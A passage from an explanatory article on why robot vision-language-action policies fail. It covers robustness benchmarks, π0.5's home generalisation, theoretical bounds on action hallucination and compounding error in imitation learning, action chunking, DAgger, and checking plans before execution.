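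On 16 simulated tasks from their pretraining, the pretrained policies were significantly better on three under normal conditions and on ten when the lighting, textures and camera positions changed. They were significantly worse on one task in each condition. Under normal conditions, that task was turning a cup upside down, and the robot never moved from its starting position in 89 of 200 runs, much like the cars that learned to stay stopped. Both kinds of policy still did worse on most tasks after the changes. These changes were mainly to the scene's appearance, so the study is weaker evidence about the swapped positions that cause many policies to fail on LIBERO-PRO.

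Other comparisons are less controlled. In *HUMANO* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid robots, the pretrained GR00T N1.7 had an average success rate of 20.0% under seven kinds of change, compared with 2.5% to 5.7% for three policies without such pretraining. These policies also differ in design, and 20% is a low success rate. Large-scale robot pretraining may not always be necessary, since *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus without it.

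*π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's paper on its model, describes tests in homes that were not in the training data. In three real homes, robots put dishes in a sink, laundry in a basket and items in a drawer, and consistently completed much of the work. For a separate experiment in mock homes, the company trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations, using the same number of examples for each, so any improvement came from the variety of the data and not the amount. Performance generally improved with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained in the test homes.

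The company also left out parts of the training data to see which mattered. Removing data from other kinds of robots made the robot significantly worse at the household tasks. Removing the captioned images and written questions from the web did not significantly affect those tasks, but it made the robot much worse at picking up kinds of objects it had never handled. Here, training on language and images did improve physical performance, by helping the robot connect an unfamiliar object with its name.

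Both versions of π0.5 started from the same pretrained model. The one that worked in unfamiliar homes was then trained on data from about 100 homes, where dishes and clothes could be almost anywhere. The one that reached for the butter's old location was instead trained on LIBERO's recordings, where each object hardly moves.

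## Why physical action fails in ways text does not

More varied training data makes robot policies more robust, but some errors might remain however much data developers collect. In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) argue that the way many policies generate movement makes some invalid movements unavoidable. These action hallucinations include movements that would bend a joint beyond its limit or pass through an obstacle.

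Their analysis assumes that the policy has access to the true state of the world, which is a large advantage. Any remaining error therefore can't come from a misread image or a missing fact, the usual explanations for a chatbot's hallucinations.

### Left, right and the gap between them

Suppose a robot has to get around a kitchen island to reach a microwave. It can pass on the left or the right, but every path in between runs into the island. In a flow-matching policy such as π0.5, a small change in the initial random noise produces a small change in the movement. So if some noise values produce a path on the left and others a path on the right, some values in between must produce a path that hits the island. Values close enough to those also lead to collisions, so the policy will sometimes draw one that does.

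How often this happens depends on the width of the gap and on how sharply the policy can switch. Let the two groups of valid movements be at least 2W apart, with only invalid movements between them, and let L be the most that the movement can change per unit of noise. Crossing the gap then takes a change in the noise of at least 2W/L. The noise follows a bell curve, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the two groups are equally likely, the narrowest possible crossing is a strip through the middle of the curve, from −W/L to W/L, so

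invalid share ≥ Φ(W/L) − Φ(−W/L) = 2Φ(W/L) − 1

When W/L is 0.1, Φ(W/L) is about 0.54, and at least 8% of the movements are invalid. (The full theorem subtracts a small term for extreme noise values, where the movement may change faster than L allows.)

A larger L lowers the bound because the policy crosses the gap within a narrower strip of noise. If L were ten times larger, W/L would be 0.01 and the minimum would fall to 0.8%. The theorem therefore describes a trade-off rather than a fixed error rate for robots, because developers usually prefer smooth policies, which have a smaller L and are more stable to train.

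A policy can also reduce the errors by favouring one side. If it goes left about 98% of the time, the strip moves into the tail of the bell curve, and with W/L still at 0.1 the minimum error rate is 0.9%. If it always goes left, the minimum is zero. This preference does little harm unless something, such as a chair, blocks the left side.

Soh and Lim tested the idea on small flow-matching and diffusion models that generated points in two dimensions, drawing a million samples for each setting. The share of invalid samples rose roughly in proportion to the number of separate groups, and it also rose with W/L. This supports the mechanism, but they did not measure L in a working robot policy, so their results don't show how many real collisions the mechanism causes. The mechanism is a poor explanation for Alpamayo's failure to brake, which followed the car's past motion.

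A policy can avoid the problem by first choosing a discrete option, such as "left" or "right", and then generating the details. It then never has to pass through the movements in between. A language model makes this kind of choice with every token, and it has no token halfway between "left" and "right". The theorem doesn't cover OpenVLA either, because OpenVLA outputs its movements as tokens. The policy can still make the wrong first choice and pick the side with the chair.

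The barrier also matters less for very small movements. A robot some distance from the island can safely turn slightly left, turn slightly right or go straight for a moment. Going straight becomes a mistake only when the robot no longer has time to get around the island. Safe actions therefore split into separate groups mostly in longer movements, or when the policy has to commit to a route.

### Small targets for contact

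A task may have only one group of valid movements and still be difficult, if that group is very thin. In Soh and Lim's example, a robot grasps a mug from the side. Seven numbers describe the grasp, but only two can vary freely: the gripper's position around the mug and its height. Those two choices determine the other five numbers, which have to be right to within some tolerance δ. The general bound is

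invalid share ≥ 1 − C × δ^(d − k) × (peak density)

Here d is the total number of values (seven), k is how many of them can vary freely (two), and C depends on the shape of the valid set. The peak density measures how tightly the policy concentrates its movements around that set. Halving the tolerance shrinks the valid region by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, so the peak density must be about 32 times higher to keep the same guarantee.

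The policy can do this either by squeezing a large region of noise into a small region of movements or by sending many separate regions of noise to the same movements. In theory, flow matching can't send separate regions to the same movements, because each of its steps is reversible. It has to squeeze, and doing all of the squeezing in one step would make the policy hard to train.

Repeated refinement spreads the squeezing over several steps. If each step can shrink distances by at most half, each tenfold tightening of the mug's tolerance adds about 2.4 to the minimum number of steps. That number grows slowly, so the precision barrier is no reason to think that generative policies can't do delicate work. A low-level controller or a touch sensor can also correct the last few millimetres after the policy has chosen roughly where to go.

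The bound assumes that the policy spreads its movements smoothly over all seven dimensions. It would not apply to a policy that always chose the same grasp for the same scene, though that grasp would still have to be accurate. Poor precision may explain some missed grasps, but not why an arm then continues the task with an empty gripper.

Text can require precision too, since one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. But the right digit is one of only ten options, and a language model can give it nearly all the probability, whereas a gripper's position has no such short list of options.

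### Multiplying the chances over a long task

Soh and Lim's third barrier concerns long tasks. They call a movement progress if it is valid and leaves the goal reachable in the steps that remain. If γ_t is the best chance of progress from any state in which the robot has t steps left and can still reach the goal, then for a task of T steps

chance of success ≤ γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γ_T

If the chance of success at each step is 99%, the chance of succeeding at 100 steps in a row is at most 37%. A robot that chose a movement ten times a second would take those 100 steps in ten seconds.

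That number is less alarming than it looks, because the definition of progress allows for recovery. A fumbled grasp doesn't end the task if the robot has time to try again, so the 1% must be the chance of a mistake that the robot can't recover from in the remaining steps. For many tasks, that chance may be far lower than the chance of any mistake.

Retries make a robot much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose a task has ten stages, and each attempt at a stage works 90% of the time. Without retries, the robot finishes 35% of its runs. With one retry per stage, each stage works 99% of the time and the robot finishes 90% of its runs. This assumes that attempts are independent, a failed attempt does no damage, and the robot detects the failure. Under state hallucination, the robot does not detect the failure, so it does not retry.

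### LeCun's argument about long texts

A well-known argument against language models uses the same multiplication. In a lecture at Harvard, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

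Miranda (2026) writes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the argument's algebra is fine but applies only if errors are independent and the model can't recover from them. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence was a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). A participant in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* gave a counterexample in which a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so its chance of being wrong goes up and then down.

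Results from later models support this objection. Gemini 4 Carbon did much worse on mathematics and symbol tasks when Kelly and colleagues reduced its reasoning effort. Less effort normally means less text, so the model was apparently more reliable when it wrote more. If every token carried the same risk of ruining the answer, writing more should have made the model less reliable.

LeCun's formula can still be about right for some texts. If a model has to list 20 obscure birthdays and gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole list will be correct about 1% of the time. Writing more won't help, because the model can't check one birthday against another the way it can check the steps of a calculation.

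The argument about robots has the same weakness, since they can also correct some mistakes, although not one that breaks a bottle.

### Imitation with tokens and with continuous movements

Neither product formula specifies how large the error is at each step. Research on imitation learning addresses the related question of how badly a policy can perform when it acts on its own, if it copies the demonstrator well on the recordings.

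The classic answer comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let T be the number of steps and ε the chance that the policy's action differs from the expert's, measured in situations that the expert encounters. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

extra cost ≤ T² × ε

If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps, the chance that it makes at least one is at most about T × ε. After the first mistake, the policy may be in situations missing from the recordings and incur the maximum penalty of 1 per step for up to T steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the expected extra penalty could be as high as 10, compared with about 0.1 if every mistake stayed isolated. Doubling the length of the task quadruples this upper limit.

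This quadratic growth is a worst case rather than a forecast. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to constructed problems in which it does occur. One of them involves predicting a sequence of symbols, so quadratic growth is not limited to machines that move.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the growth can disappear. They studied policies trained with log loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models learn to predict tokens with the same loss. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − q,

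lost reward ≤ 8R × log(2N/q) / n

where R is the most reward a run can earn, N is the number of policies the training could choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. T doesn't appear in the formula. The proof bounds the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run. The older method multiplied an average error per step by the number of steps, which can count one bad run many times over.

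The result holds only if one of the N policies matches the expert exactly, the total reward doesn't grow with the task's length T, and the same network handles every step. If different networks handle different steps, N grows. If the robot earns reward at every step, the loss grows in proportion to T. If the expert also varies its choices at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T².

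The first condition is doubtful for many robots, because a person demonstrating a task may see or feel things that the robot's sensors miss. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner that can't copy the expert everywhere has to make some mistakes, and needs to interact with its environment as well as learn from recordings.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a further problem with continuous movements. Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. This is possible when the actions are tokens, but a policy that outputs a steering angle can come within a thousandth of a degree of the right value and still never equal it. Turning the angle into a token makes exact matches possible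 again, but it leaves a rounding error, which can grow as the machine moves. OpenVLA's tokens therefore protect it from the gap between left and right, but not necessarily from accumulating error.

Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of problems in which the error on the recordings shrinks as demonstrations are added, but the error in use is at least a constant times

min(1.05^T × ε, cap)

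where ε is now the typical size of the error on the recordings. After 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130, and after 200 it is about 17,000. This happens even though the systems are stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away both when nobody is steering and when the expert is.

The construction uses two possible worlds. The expert corrects drift successfully in each, but the correction that stabilizes one world destabilizes the other. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell which world the policy is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but then the policy wouldn't be imitating the expert. Whatever the policy learns from the recordings, its corrections will amplify small errors in one of the two worlds. In a simulation of such a system, a policy that did nothing had larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

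The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, have no memory and add, at most, the same kind of random noise in every state. It also assumes that the system's dynamics are unknown to the learner and that the learner cannot practise. The figure of 1.05 comes from the constructed problems, not from measurements of a robot. If the system is unstable by itself, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. But ordinary imitation avoids this growth if the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations.

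Errors don't always accumulate in continuous control. Foster and colleagues trained policies to control a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and the gap between policy and expert did not grow with the length of the task. Length also made little difference in their small experiments with generated text. The theory identifies a kind of error growth that exact token matching can prevent and approximate matching sometimes can't. It doesn't establish that robots must accumulate errors and chatbots don't.

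### Acting for longer without looking

Many robot policies predict a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, and carry out several of them before using a new image. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that this can reduce errors, even though the robot can't react in the meantime.

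In a stable system, a small disturbance fades on its own. A policy that reacts at every step can amplify it through repeated, slightly wrong corrections. Carrying out a whole chunk of predicted movements before reacting again gives the disturbance time to fade. If the chunks are long enough, the error in use stays within a constant multiple of the error on the recordings, however long the task. The required length depends only logarithmically on the system's properties, so fairly short chunks can be enough. The robot has to carry out the whole chunk, because if it predicts ten movements and uses only the first, it still reacts at every step and can still amplify the disturbance.

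A robot arm often meets the stability condition because the policy only chooses where the gripper should go, and a fast controller moves it there. A car is different if the policy controls the steering wheel directly, because a slightly wrong steering angle makes the car keep drifting until something corrects it.

Soh and Lim's product bound also shows a limit to the benefit of chunking. Grouping 100 steps into chunks of ten leaves ten decisions. If each single step has a 99% chance of success, ten in a row succeed about 90% of the time, so chunks improve the bound only if each one succeeds more often than that. A long chunk is harder to get right, especially in contact tasks, where every movement has to be precise. It also delays any reaction to a person who steps in front of the robot. For these reasons, many developers have the robot carry out only the first part of each chunk, which gives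 up some of the stabilising effect that Zhang and colleagues describe. The best length depends on the task, and neither paper offers a formula that a developer could apply without knowing a lot about the system.

### Showing the policy how to recover

Chunking doesn't help a policy that has never learned what to do after a mistake. The oldest remedy is to collect that information directly. In DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, the partly trained policy acts, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The training program adds these examples to the data and trains the policy again. If one wrong action costs at most u when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most

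u × T × ε

with ε now measured in situations that the policy itself reaches. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². When a single mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

DAgger needs an expert who can label one situation after another without being in control, and it lets an unfinished policy act, which is a serious drawback for a car in traffic. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simpler method that keeps the expert in control and adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions. It records the action the expert intended, not the disturbed one, so the policy learns how the expert returns to the normal path. In their theory, one round of data collection is enough if the system and the expert respond smoothly and the expert can bring the system back to that path. In simulations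 of a running robot, strong enough disturbances worked about as well as more complicated methods with repeated rounds.

However, the disturbed runs shouldn't replace the ordinary ones. The disturbances shift the whole path, so a policy that learned only from disturbed runs could keep a permanent error. Zhao and colleagues used a related idea when they trained on return movements.

Reinforcement learning can also take a policy into the situations that its own mistakes create, without an expert to label them, but only if the policy gets to act during training. Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem still applies to offline reinforcement learning, which uses recordings and rewards without any practice. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that practices in a simulator, but that policy learns to recover from mistakes in the simulator, where objects may slip or bend differently than in the real world.

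More training doesn't eliminate the actions between going left and going right, as long as the policy still generates both from smoothly varying noise. Reinforcement learning could make collisions rarer by teaching the policy to switch more sharply between the two or always to go left.

### Checking a plan before carrying it out

A robot can also generate several plans, check each with a separate program and carry out the first one that passes. This works well for short tasks. If 37% of 100-step plans succeed, and the program approves every good plan and 1% of the bad ones, about 98% of the approved plans will be good.

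If a task has 1,000 steps with the same chance of success at each, only about one plan in 23,000 is good. Bad plans are so common that even if the checking program wrongly approves only 1% of them, fewer than one approved plan in 200 will work. Generating more plans doesn't help, because it also gives the checking program more chances to approve a bad one.

Checking in stages is far better. If the robot divides the 1,000 steps into ten stages and gets a plan approved for each stage before moving to the next, about 84% of the complete plans will be good. This assumes that the checking program is as accurate for each stage as before and that a good plan for one stage never spoils the next.

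Soh and Lim reach a more general version of this conclusion. If the share of good plans among new candidates grows only as a fixed power of the number of attempts, the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the length of the task. The number needed grows only in proportion to the length if each round multiplies that share by a constant factor. One way to achieve this is to reject whole families of plans together. For instance, when the first movement hits the kitchen island, a search program can discard every plan that begins with that movement.

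Classical planners have worked this way for decades, because the difficulties come partly from the tasks. The routes to the left and right of the island are separate for any robot, and a hand-written program that averaged them would also drive into it. But a planner that tests each segment for collisions doesn't need to average them. Small tolerances can still be a problem, because a planner that tries random positions will seldom land in a narrow passage, so it may take a long time to find a path or find none. That is usually a safer failure than an invalid movement, although a car in moving traffic can't wait long for a plan.

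Long tasks are also hard for classical planners, because the number of possible action sequences grows very quickly and every movement can go slightly wrong in the real world. The planners' guarantees also depend on an accurate description of the world, which Uber's planner in Tempe lacked.

Testing before use is often more reliable for text than for physical action. A program can test computer code by running it as often as necessary before anyone uses it. A robot can only test its plan in a simulation or with a model that predicts what will happen, and where those predictions are wrong, a bad plan may pass the test.
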